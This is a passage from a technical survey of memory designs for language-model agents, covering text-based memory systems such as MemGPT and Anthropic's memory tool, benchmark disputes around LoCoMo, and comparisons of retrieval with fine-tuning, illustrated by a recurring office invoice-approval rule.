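The clearest case of text taking the place of trained memory came from a group at ETH Zürich. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *RecurrentGPT*, took the LSTM, the standard sequence network of the early 2010s, and replaced each of its vectors with text. They used the result to write novels. An LSTM computes

$$(o_{t+1},\,h_{t+1},\,c_{t+1})=\mathrm{LSTM}(x_{t+1},\,h_t,\,c_t;\;\theta)$$

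and RecurrentGPT computes

$$(o_{t+1},\,x_{t+1},\,h_{t+1},\,c_{t+1})=\mathrm{RecurrentGPT}(o_t,\,x_t,\,h_t,\,c_t;\;\theta,\,P)$$

The symbols correspond as follows.

| Symbol | LSTM | RecurrentGPT |
|---|---|---|
| $o$ | Output vector | A passage of the novel, 200 to 400 words |
| $x$ | Input vector | A plan for the next passage, 3 to 5 sentences |
| $h$ | Hidden-state vector | Short-term memory, 10 to 20 sentences |
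| $c$ | Cell-state vector | Long-term memory, made of summaries of all earlier passages |
| $\theta$ | Weights trained for the task | ChatGPT's frozen weights |
| $P$ | None | A prompt |

At each step, RecurrentGPT searches the long-term memory for material related to the plan and puts it into the prompt with the short-term memory and the previous passage. ChatGPT then writes the next passage, suggests three plans for what could follow, and rewrites the short-term memory, following an instruction to drop what is no longer relevant and add what is new. An LSTM instead learns through gradient descent which parts of its state to keep.

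A writer can read the short-term memory and correct it before the next passage, whereas nobody could correct an LSTM's hidden state by hand. If the memory lists a character as dead when she has only left town, changing one sentence may prevent the mistake from spreading through later chapters.

Zhou and colleagues also had a practical reason for using text. Earlier researchers had built recurrence into transformers by changing the network, which nobody outside OpenAI could do to ChatGPT. Likewise, when Zhou and colleagues compared RecurrentGPT with DOC, an existing story-writing system, they had to leave out one of DOC's components because it needed access to the weights.

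In pairwise comparisons of science-fiction novels, readers found RecurrentGPT's novels more coherent than those from this version of DOC, by 59.3% to 38.1%. They also found the full system's novels more coherent than those written without long-term memory (71.3% to 27.8%) or without short-term memory (65.1% to 31.0%).

These results show that the written memories helped ChatGPT, but not that paragraphs store information better than vectors, because every competing system was also built on ChatGPT. The longest novels had about 6,000 words, or roughly 8,000 tokens, although the paper's title refers to text of arbitrary length. A novel of that size would fill only a small part of a current context window.

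### MemGPT: a model that edits its own input

In the designs so far, software decides when the model writes and what it reads. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, gave much of that control to the model. They borrowed the idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains. In MemGPT, the context window plays the part of the fast memory. It holds:

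- fixed instructions, including descriptions of the functions the model can call;
- the working context, a block of limited size for key facts, which the model can edit;
- recent messages, with a summary of older ones at the front.

Outside the window, one database stores every message and another stores longer texts.

The model reads and writes these stores through function calls (also called tool calls). When the window is about 70 percent full, the software inserts a warning so the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the software removes about half the messages and adds their content to the summary, but the model can still search for the originals. The model can also request another turn right after a function call, so it can search, read the result and search again.

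If the manager raised the invoice limit to 8,000 euros, the model could call a function to replace the old sentence in its working context. Bae and colleagues had trained a classifier on labelled pairs of sentences to make this kind of decision, whereas MemGPT's developers gave the model written instructions.

Packer and colleagues tested recall on the Multi-Session Chat dataset by adding a question about a detail from the earlier sessions. Models without MemGPT received a summary of those sessions, while models using MemGPT could search all the messages.

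| Model | Correct with a summary | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to give the model the full conversation. Five sessions of about a dozen messages each, at Packer and colleagues' own estimate of 50 tokens per message, come to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's window of 8,192. The questions also favoured search, because the prompt for writing them ruled out any that a short description of the person could answer. So the test shows how much detail a summary loses, but not whether MemGPT is better than including the full conversation.

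In a second test, the model searched 140 pairs of random identifiers for the one paired with a given identifier, and sometimes had to look up that result in turn. GPT-4 alone got none right once there were three extra lookups. With MemGPT, its accuracy didn't fall even with four. All the pairs took up about 8,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-4's context window, so the benefit came mainly from looking things up one at a time rather than from extra storage.

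*MemOS* (2025), which proposes a competing system, argues that giving a model tools for editing memory leaves larger problems unsolved, such as how a company controls access to the records and tracks their versions.

### Fading memories and stored programs

MemGPT keeps old messages indefinitely. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, let a companion chatbot forget, using a curve from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

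$$R=e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is how much of a memory remains after time $t$. Its strength $S$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the chatbot recalls it, which also resets $t$ to 0. After two units of time, $R$ is 0.14 for a memory the chatbot has never recalled and 0.51 for one it has recalled twice. Zhong and colleagues added this forgetting rule to make the chatbot seem more natural, and they did not test it separately. It would work poorly in an office, because an instruction about unusually large bills could fade before the next such bill arrives.

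The agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stores program code. It plays Minecraft by having GPT-4 write JavaScript functions, such as one that makes a stone shovel. The software runs each function and returns any errors to GPT-4, which gets up to four rounds to fix it. If GPT-4, in a separate call, judges that the task succeeded, the software adds the function to a library. For a new task, the software searches descriptions of the stored functions and gives GPT-4 the five functions whose descriptions match best, which GPT-4 can use in new programs.

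Wang and colleagues then moved the agent, with no possessions, to a new world and asked it to make four items it had never made before. It took an average of 18 to 21 rounds to make each one with the library, while the successful attempts without it took 26 to 36. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed every time without Voyager's library but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with it. Each agent had only three attempts per item, so the exact figures are uncertain.

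Code is a borderline case of text memory, because only someone who knows JavaScript can read it. Its one advantage over a sentence is that a person can run it to see what it does.

### What these designs used instead of training

The six systems had different ways of deciding when to write and what to read back.

| System | When it writes | How text gets back into the input |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | At every step, with reflections when enough has happened | A score combining recency, importance and relevance |
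| Reflexion | After a failed attempt | The latest notes go in automatically |
| RecurrentGPT | After every passage | Short-term memory goes in automatically, and software searches the rest |
| MemGPT | When the model calls a function, with every message saved automatically | Working context stays in the input, and the model searches the rest |
| MemoryBank | During conversations, with daily summaries | Software searches conversations and summaries |
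| Voyager | After a program passes a check | Software searches descriptions of programs |

Researchers set the details of these agents' memory systems by hand, down to the 0.995 decay factor in Park and colleagues' recency formula and the 70 percent context usage that triggers MemGPT's warning. In a Neural Turing Machine, gradient descent would have tuned these choices.

The designs also depended on training that others had already done. Reflexion did not improve StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, which solved 26 percent of the HumanEval problems with or without it. MemGPT worked much less well on documents with GPT-3.5, which was worse at function calls. In Voyager, GPT-4 obtained 5.7 times as many different items as GPT-3.5. The developers could do without training because OpenAI's models were already good at following long instructions and writing code.

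### Missed records and invented details

Many of the reported failures happened even though the agent had already stored the right information. In the simulated town, an agent named Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard that Sam was a candidate. Another agent, Tom, retrieved his plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but not the conversation in which he had heard about the party. As a result, he knew what he would do there but wasn't sure the party was happening.

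Because MemGPT let the model control retrieval, the model could in principle page through search results until it found the right document, but it often stopped too early. In the lookup test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo also made too few searches when a lookup took several steps.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often MemoryBank found the relevant memory separately from how well it answered the question. In English, MemoryBank found the relevant memory for 81 percent of questions when it ran on ChatGLM, an open model, but its answers scored 44 percent for correctness. With ChatGPT, it found the memory for 76 percent of questions, but its answers scored 72 percent.

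The characters also said things that were not in their records. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist in ChatGPT's training text. Since characters store what they hear in conversation, such a statement could become a record in someone else's memory, where it would look just like a true one.

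Other errors built up gradually. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, and after enough of them she claimed to be very interested in literature, which her original description did not include. Her character could drift from that description even if each record was accurate.

GPT-4 also made things up in Voyager. It proposed making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. But those mistakes usually produced an error message when the program ran, which GPT-4 could use to correct them. The town had no equivalent check for what Isabella said about Sam.

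## 2024–2026: memory as files the agent edits with tools

By 2025, companies were selling memory as a separate product that developers could add to an agent. A common design, used by Mem0 among others, extracts short facts from conversations and keeps them in a vector database. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) describes a Mem0 setup in which a model reads a conversation in batches and writes out separate facts. A vector search then returns the 20 facts closest to each question.

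The model that extracts the facts has to predict which ones will matter before anyone has asked a question. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests, extraction reduced conversations of about 101,600 tokens to about 2,900 tokens of facts. Extraction also takes many model calls. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that Mem0 processed about twice as many input tokens as the conversation contained, and A-Mem processed 21 times as many.

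Other developers give the model a folder of text files and tools for reading and editing them. Letta, a company whose researchers created MemGPT, argues in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) that models are good at this because they are trained heavily on coding tasks, which involve constant work with files. A specialised memory tool may be unfamiliar to them. A file tool also returns text, so the model can read the result and decide what to look for next. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) lists files as one of three main designs for long-term memory, alongside vector databases and graphs of linked facts.

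### Anthropic's memory tool

Anthropic released a memory tool for its Claude models in September 2025. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes six commands: view, create, str_replace (which replaces one piece of text with another), insert, delete and rename. The model issues these commands as tool calls, and the developer's software carries them out on storage the developer controls.

The office's developer turns the tool on by adding a short entry to each request and writing code to handle the commands. The API then adds an instruction for the model to check its memory directory first and to assume that its context could be reset at any moment. The tool could then handle the rule about Dana like this.

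| When | What the model requests | What the software returns |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, at the start | View the folder `/memories` | A listing with no files |
| Monday, after the manager's message | Create `/memories/approvals.md` containing "Invoices over 5,000 euros need Dana's approval." | Confirmation and the file's path |
| Thursday, when the bill arrives | View the folder | A listing that shows `approvals.md` and its size |
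| Thursday, next step | View `approvals.md` | The rule, with a line number |
| Weeks later, when the limit rises | Replace "over 5,000 euros" with "over 8,000 euros" | Confirmation and the edited lines |

The replace command needs an exact match. If the old text is missing from the file or appears more than once, the recommended behaviour is to return an error and change nothing. A request to replace just "5,000" would fail if the same file also had a 5,000-euro travel budget, and the model would have to quote a longer phrase.

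None of the six commands searches the files. The model chooses which to open based on their names and sizes, so it needs to name them well. If it had put the rule in `parking_and_holidays.md` on Monday, it might not open that file on Thursday. It could also miss a rule near the end of a long file, because the view command cuts off files longer than 16,000 characters unless the model specifies which lines to view.

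Anthropic explains that `/memories` is only a prefix, which the software can map to a folder, a database or encrypted storage, so the memories don't have to be stored as real files. The developer is also responsible for security. For example, the software must reject requests for anything outside `/memories`, and Anthropic recommends filtering out sensitive information even though Claude usually refuses to write it down.

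### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced the tool together with context editing, which removes old tool results from the context window as it fills up. On an internal set of complex search tasks, the two features together improved performance by 39 percent over the baseline, and context editing alone improved it by 29 percent. In a 100-turn web search test, context editing reduced token use by 84 percent and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exhausted the context window.

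Most of the improvement on the search tasks therefore came from deleting old material. If both percentages are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved performance by

$$\frac{1.39}{1.29}-1\approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percent. Anthropic gives no result for the memory tool alone, and the 84 percent figure concerns only context editing. It also doesn't give the baseline score or the number of tasks. The announcement describes long searches rather than work spread over several days, so it is hard to tell from these figures how well the tool would preserve a rule from Monday to Thursday.

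### CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and other files

Programmers were already giving their agents files to read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and OpenAI's Codex and several other agents use a shared format called AGENTS.md. These files typically contain a project's conventions, the commands for running its tests, and an overview of its code. People write many of them by hand, but coding agents can also generate them. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) suggests viewing CLAUDE.md as the earliest simple form of agent memory.

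Agents now keep their own notes in similar files. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, writes lasting facts to MEMORY.md and keeps a separate file of notes for each day. Red Hat reports that OpenClaw searches these files by keyword and optionally by vector, and saves important details before shortening a long conversation. *Markdown is not agent memory*, by Zep, which sells a memory database, describes two other products. Letta's agents always have the contents of one folder in their input, but see only the names and descriptions of other files until they open them. Manus, a general-purpose agent, drops a web page's text from its context as long as it has kept the address.

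Two studies tested whether instruction files help coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories that contain such files. The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written a file. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, while developers' own files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the generated files increased costs by 20 to 23 percent.

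The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But overviews of the code did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran newer versions of two agents on tasks from three projects, three times under each condition. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed all the tests.

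| What the agent received | Claude Code (15 tasks) | Codex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| AGENTS.md in every request | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Notes to open when needed | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The differences are small, but Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point difference only 57 percent of the time. In runs that narrowly failed, he found that the agents had made programming mistakes and were not missing facts that a file could have supplied. One file did appear to save time by warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished 23 percent sooner on average, but the comparison covers only five tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

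These results probably don't apply to the rule about Dana. A coding agent can learn most of what it needs by reading the code, but nothing on a bill for 6,200 euros shows that Dana has to approve it. The finding that agents generally followed the instructions in the files is more relevant to the office. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for unusual requirements that the agent couldn't find elsewhere.

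### Why not keep the whole transcript?

With a context window of a million tokens, an agent could reread everything it has ever been told instead of keeping notes. This is a strong option for accuracy. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared it with Mem0 on three sets of questions about past conversations. For Mem0, the cheaper GPT-5-nano extracted the facts and GPT-5-mini then answered the questions.

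| Benchmark | Average conversation, in tokens | Whole transcript, GPT-5-mini | Whole transcript, GPT-OSS-120B | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 | 92.9% | 81.7% | 57.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 23,000 | 69.8% | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| LongMemEval | 101,600 | 82.4% | 48.2% | 49.0% |

The transcript always performed best with GPT-5-mini, but with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it did no better than Mem0 on the longest conversations. The benchmarks use different questions, so length may not be the only cause, but the result fits Anthropic's warning that accuracy falls as the input grows.

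The transcript's other problem is cost. Extracting facts from a LongMemEval conversation cost 4.35 cents, and each question after that cost 0.13 cents. Sending the whole transcript cost 2.93 cents at the full price. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit assume that after the first question the provider's cache cuts the price of the input by 90 percent. Even then, Mem0 becomes cheaper after about ten questions. If the cache expires between questions, as it might for an agent that handles one bill a day, Mem0 is cheaper from the second question:

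$$2\times 2.93=5.86 \quad\text{cents, compared with}\quad 4.35+2\times 0.13=4.61$$

The transcript also keeps growing. If the office agent handled 100,000 tokens a week, it would fill a million-token window in ten weeks.

A third option is to store the whole transcript outside the context window and search it. Cai and colleagues' system, Threader, divides conversations by topic without rewriting them, then finds relevant parts with vectors and word matching. On LongMemEval, with GPT-5-mini writing the answers, Threader scored 90.6 percent and Mem0 scored 57.2 percent. Threader also scored higher than the whole transcript did in the table (82.4 percent), though the two studies used different models to grade the answers.

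Extraction still has some advantages. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, Threader correctly answered 63 percent of questions about users' preferences, while MemOS, which builds its own memory records, correctly answered all of them. A preference may become clear only from several remarks, and a system that has already combined them leaves less work for the answering model.

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes an even simpler design, GrepMem. The software adds every message and tool result to a plain text log. When the context window fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The model can search the log with grep, a standard command that finds lines matching a pattern, so a search for "invoice" would return the rule about Dana word for word.

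Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use this memory and several alternatives, all with a window of 32,768 tokens. On ContextBench, where the model reads up to 968,000 tokens of records before it sees the questions, GrepMem scored 95 to 97 percent. Methods that only summarised or deleted old material scored at most 21 percent. The test suits grep very well because the answers are exact values and counts of log entries. On sets of research questions, GrepMem's lead over summarising was smaller, at 8.8 percentage points, and it beat a memory modelled on MemGPT by 7.0 points.

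### LoCoMo and the scores companies report

Much of the argument about memory products relies on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long invented conversations and nearly 2,000 questions about them. In August 2025, Letta put the conversations in files and gave an agent tools to search them. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, scored 74.0 percent, compared with the 68.5 percent Mem0 had reported for its best version.

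Letta presented this result as a success for ordinary files, but its software had also computed embeddings for them, and its rules required the agent to start with a vector search. The result is better evidence for letting a model search the original text several times with queries it writes itself. The agent could turn "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" into a search for "Calvin motivation setbacks" and try again if that failed.

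The companies also disagree about a LoCoMo score that Mem0 had published earlier for MemGPT. MemGPT's creators at Letta could not work out how Mem0 had loaded the conversations into their system, and they say Mem0 did not answer their questions. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) lists three complaints from Mem0 users about LoCoMo's accuracy or failed attempts to reproduce Mem0's published scores.

The LoCoMo benchmark has errors. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.4 percent of the reference answers are wrong, and adds that some questions test reasoning more than memory. In *LazyMem* (2026), three people checked 314 questions and found 19 wrong answers, a similar rate. According to *ATANT v1.1*, 444 of the 446 questions that a system should decline to answer have no reference answer. Researchers often leave that category out.

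Scoring makes an even bigger difference. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) scored the same answers both by counting the words they shared with the reference answers and by asking a model whether they were correct. The scores differed by 27.5 points. Grading by a model can also be lenient. The grading prompt printed in *Cognis* (2026), adapted from Mem0's, includes an instruction to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic". By that standard, an answer that gives Dana's limit as 8,000 euros might pass when the correct figure is 5,000.

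Each company ran its own test, so Letta's lead of 5.5 points is weak evidence that its method is better. LoCoMo's conversations are also too short to show that an agent needs a separate memory. They average 16,000 tokens, and GPT-5-mini scored 92.9 percent just by reading them.

Researchers have made harder benchmarks, including LongMemEval, BEAM and *Locomo-Plus* (2026), which tries to test more than recall of facts. MemoryAgentBench tests whether a system can resolve conflicting information, and MemoryArena uses tasks that depend on earlier sessions. These two are closer to the office's problem, where the agent has to apply the current limit to a new bill. LongMemEval has a few reported errors of its own.

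### Files or a database?

Zep and Mem0 both argue that files work as memory for a small, single agent with one user, but poorly for anything beyond that. Both sell alternatives, but the problems they describe are real. Mem0's *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File?* (2026) puts the limit at about 200 memories that rarely change, though it reports no test to support that number.

#### Searching a large store

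Mem0's main objection to memory files is that an agent has to load the whole file into every request. Loading 100,000 tokens for each of 10,000 requests a day at $3 per million tokens would cost $3,000 a day, though Mem0's article mistakenly gives the total as $3. But this objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's tool, Letta's agents or GrepMem, where the model opens or searches only part of the store.

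Zep's version is harder to answer. Zep points out that a model choosing from a long list of file names has little information about what each file contains. Searching the contents can help, but only if the model guesses the right words. In Mem0's example, a search for "frontend framework" misses a note about moving "from React to Svelte", even though both are frontend frameworks. A vector search could find the note by its meaning, but a model using grep would also have to try "React".

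*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 LongMemEval questions. When the results went straight into the model's input, grep did better in all ten combinations of model and agent software. With Codex, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 93.1 percent with grep and 75.9 percent with vector search. When Codex instead put the results in a file that the model had to open, the grep score fell to 55.2 percent, so an extra step can cause many failures even with ordinary file tools.

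The results also varied widely between experiments. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code with grep and the complete conversation history, scored 76.7 percent in the first experiment and 94.0 percent in the second. That gap is larger than most of the differences between grep and vector search. In the second experiment, vector search also beat grep for several combinations of model and software. Sen and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the model and the software around it.

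Repeated searching can also use many tokens. In *LMEB* (2026), an agent using grep on LoCoMo found relevant passages better than embedding models did, but it used an average of 80,300 tokens for a simple question and 208,600 for one that combined several facts. The average for a simple question was about five times the length of an average LoCoMo conversation.

#### Facts that change

When the invoice limit rises to 8,000 euros, the agent can overwrite the old rule or add the new one below it. Zep argues against both, because overwriting removes the record that the limit was 5,000 euros when Thursday's bill arrived, which an auditor may need, and adding a line leaves both limits in the file. Version control software such as Git keeps the old text, but it records when someone edited a line, not when the rule applied. Zep's database stores start and end dates for each fact and links it to its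 source.

A text note can contain the same information, for example "Since 1 June, invoices over 8,000 euros need Dana's approval (manager's email; the limit was 5,000 before)." But an agent writing freely may leave out the date and source, which a database can require. An append-only log like GrepMem's keeps both messages in order, though the model still has to find the later one.

Mem0 has not eliminated the problem either. Mem0 says its current system stores a new fact beside the old one and relies on search to rank the newer one higher. If that ranking fails, the model receives the same two conflicting limits as a model reading a file.

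#### Several agents writing at once

If two agents read `approvals.md` at the same time, and each adds a rule and saves the whole file, the later save erases the other agent's rule. Databases can prevent this, and both companies cite the problem as a reason to use one.

A developer can have both, because Anthropic's tool allows the files that the model sees to be stored in a database. Its insert and replace commands change only part of a file, so both new rules are kept if the software runs the commands one at a time. If both agents try to change the same limit, the second request fails because the text it was supposed to replace is no longer there.

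These measures don't help when related facts are in different files. One agent may record that Dana has left while another writes a rule that sends bills to her. The edits don't interfere with each other, so the software reports no error, and an ordinary database wouldn't report one either. Zep says its system checks new facts against existing ones, but its article gives a figure only for speed, not for how often the check is right.

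#### Deciding to write the note

Neither kind of storage helps if the agent never saves the information. Red Hat asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a weather service for a project called Beacon, then started a new session and asked it to continue. With its standard Markdown memory, the agent had no record of the project, although it had saved the user's name and preferences in other tests. With a Mem0 plugin, which extracts facts after every turn, it continued the work immediately.

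This was a single example, and it compared automatic saving with saving at the model's discretion more than it compared a database with files. GrepMem also saves everything automatically, but to a plain text file.

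## 2023–2026: lessons written as text compared with lessons trained into weights

An office that runs its own open model could train the rule about Dana into the weights instead of keeping it in a file. Since 2023, researchers have compared the two methods. Their results help show whether text is still worth choosing when a developer has both options.

### Learning the news

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested three open models with 7 billion weights each on events too recent to be in their training data. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023 and used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions from them. In some runs, they added the article passages closest to each question to the model's input. In others, they fine-tuned the model to predict the text of the articles, with or without ten paraphrases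 of each passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No help | Passages in the input | Trained on the articles | Trained on articles and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 |

After training on the articles alone, Llama 2 scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. All three models improved as the number of paraphrases grew, which suggests that models need to see a new fact in many wordings before they can use it. Even with ten paraphrases, they scored 19 to 31 points lower than with retrieval. Combining training with retrieval didn't help. Mistral scored 83.0 percent with both, slightly less than with retrieved passages alone.

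The test suited retrieval, because every question came from a single passage that the search could find. The models were also small by current standards. But the gaps are large, and the rule about Dana, like the facts tested, is specific and appears in one place.

### A trained fact may work in only one direction

Paraphrases probably help because fine-tuning can tie a fact to the wording the model learned it in. A model trained on "B's mother is A" may fail to answer "Who is A's son?", a failure known as the reversal curse. Similarly, a model trained on "Invoices over 5,000 euros need Dana's approval" might fail to answer "What does Dana approve?"

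In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information through fine-tuning and, separately, as text in its input. They used invented facts so that pretraining could not help. One dataset described fictional celebrities, and the test questions reversed the statements the model had been given about them. The fine-tuned model answered almost none correctly, while the model with the text in its input answered nearly all of them correctly.

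The difference was smaller on other tests. One dataset used made-up words to describe 110 categories of animals and objects, with many connected facts. After fine-tuning alone, the model got some reversals right, perhaps because related facts gave it another way to infer the answer. Putting the text in the input still worked moderately better overall, but it had little advantage on categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

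Lampinen and colleagues then improved the training by having a model read the original data in its input and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. With these additions, fine-tuning often did better than putting text in the input. So the weights can hold a fact in a form the model can use flexibly, but the reasoning has to be done before training and cover the kinds of questions that may come up. A model that reads the fact from a note does that reasoning when a question comes up.

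A smaller Gemini model was worse at using text in its input, and on some tests, including logical deductions, it did better after ordinary fine-tuning than when given the data as text. The larger model also had trouble with long inputs, and for the biggest datasets the researchers included only an eighth of the documents in the input.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many purposes, and gradient descent changes them to reduce the error on the new examples, even if that harms old abilities. Developers can mix old training data with the new to limit forgetting, but the amount of old data they need to include grows as the model learns more.

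Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a model with 1.3 billion weights forgot when it was trained on new facts. They taught it 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one fact at a time and in many wordings. Then they tested it on Natural Questions, which covers other facts, and scored the answers by F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words in an answer match the correct answer. The score fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning and by 71 percent with a LoRA adapter. Removing the adapter would restore the original score but also lose the new facts.

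A lower learning rate makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, so the model forgets less but also learns less. Lin and colleagues show this with full fine-tuning under a simpler training method.

| Learning rate | F1 on the new facts | F1 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Training had probably hardly changed the model in the first row, since much lower learning rates gave the same scores. If so, the model was poor at Natural Questions from the start, and the 89 percent drop was a loss of about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows forgetting, but a large commercial model might forget more or less than this one.

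### Training only a few slots

Continual learning means training a model on new information over a long period without losing what it knew before. Lin and colleagues approach this by changing very few weights at a time. They replace one layer of the transformer with a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. For every token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the current input and blends their values. This resembles the Neural Turing Machine's content addressing, except that the layer reads only 128 slots per token and their contents are weights that stay the same from one request to the next.

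Training all the slots that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of them also do general work such as handling grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\times\log\frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the model reads slot $i$ while processing the current batch of training text, $N$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n(i)$ is the number of those batches for which the model reads the slot. Lin and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 batches.

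Suppose a batch about Dana makes 10,000 reads. It reads slot A 100 times, but 900 of the 1,000 ordinary batches also use that slot, so its score is 0.01 × log(1001/901), or about 0.001. It reads slot B 20 times, but only four ordinary batches use it, so its score is 0.002 × log(1001/5), or about 0.011. Training would change B before A. For single facts, Lin and colleagues changed the 500 highest-scoring slots and left the rest of the model unchanged.

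With the sparse method, the score on Natural Questions fell by only 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods. Part of the advantage came from the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments. Lin and colleagues used the best optimiser for each method, and a simpler one further reduced forgetting with the sparse method. They report that the model also forgot less with the sparse method when all three used the same optimiser.

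The table of slots doesn't make the model's memory readable. Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical fact involves 100 to 500 slots, and in their printed examples, 25 to 100 of these had to be trained before the model answered correctly. A manager could list the slots that changed after training on the rule about Dana, but she would see only numbers.

In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory tables to a finished model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, instead of including them from pretraining onwards. Replacing three of its layers with the tables made the model worse at first, and they had to train the tables on general conversations to restore its abilities. Sparse training then taught the model new facts with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics. But full fine-tuning also taught it little of the new material, so the comparison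 might have been closer with better tuning. With half a billion weights, the model is also much smaller than those companies normally use for agents.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Lampinen and colleagues used fixed prompts to write extra training data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better data for itself. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

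1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
2. The software fine-tunes the model on that list with LoRA.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers train the model to write more self-edits like those that led to the best answers.

Fine-tuning a model directly on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, led it to answer 33.5 percent of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on SEAL's self-edits raised that to 47.0 percent and worked better than using training data written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The model still got more than half the questions wrong, even though it had just been trained on material from those passages.

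Self-edits are ordinary sentences, so a developer could keep them as a record of what the model was trained on. The record would not show what the model had retained, especially after later updates. *STABLE* (2025) points out that SEAL has no check on forgetting, so a series of edits can overwrite what the model learned earlier. It proposes testing each edit and rejecting or weakening those that cause too much forgetting.

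Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on puzzles from ARC, where a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. Each self-edit specified how to vary the examples and how to train on them. After the model had learned to write self-edits, 72.5 percent of them led to a correct solution, up from 20 percent before this training. With the examples only in its input, the same model solved none of the puzzles.

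This is the clearest case here of trained weights doing what text could not, but the experiment was small. The 72.5 percent success rate represents 29 successes out of 40, from five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right training. The model had only a billion weights, and small models tend to be poor at learning from their input.

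### GEPA: improving a prompt by reading about failures

Skills might seem better suited to weights than facts are, because practice can teach habits that are hard to describe. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a skill a model could put into words. Its method starts with a short prompt and improves it without changing the weights.

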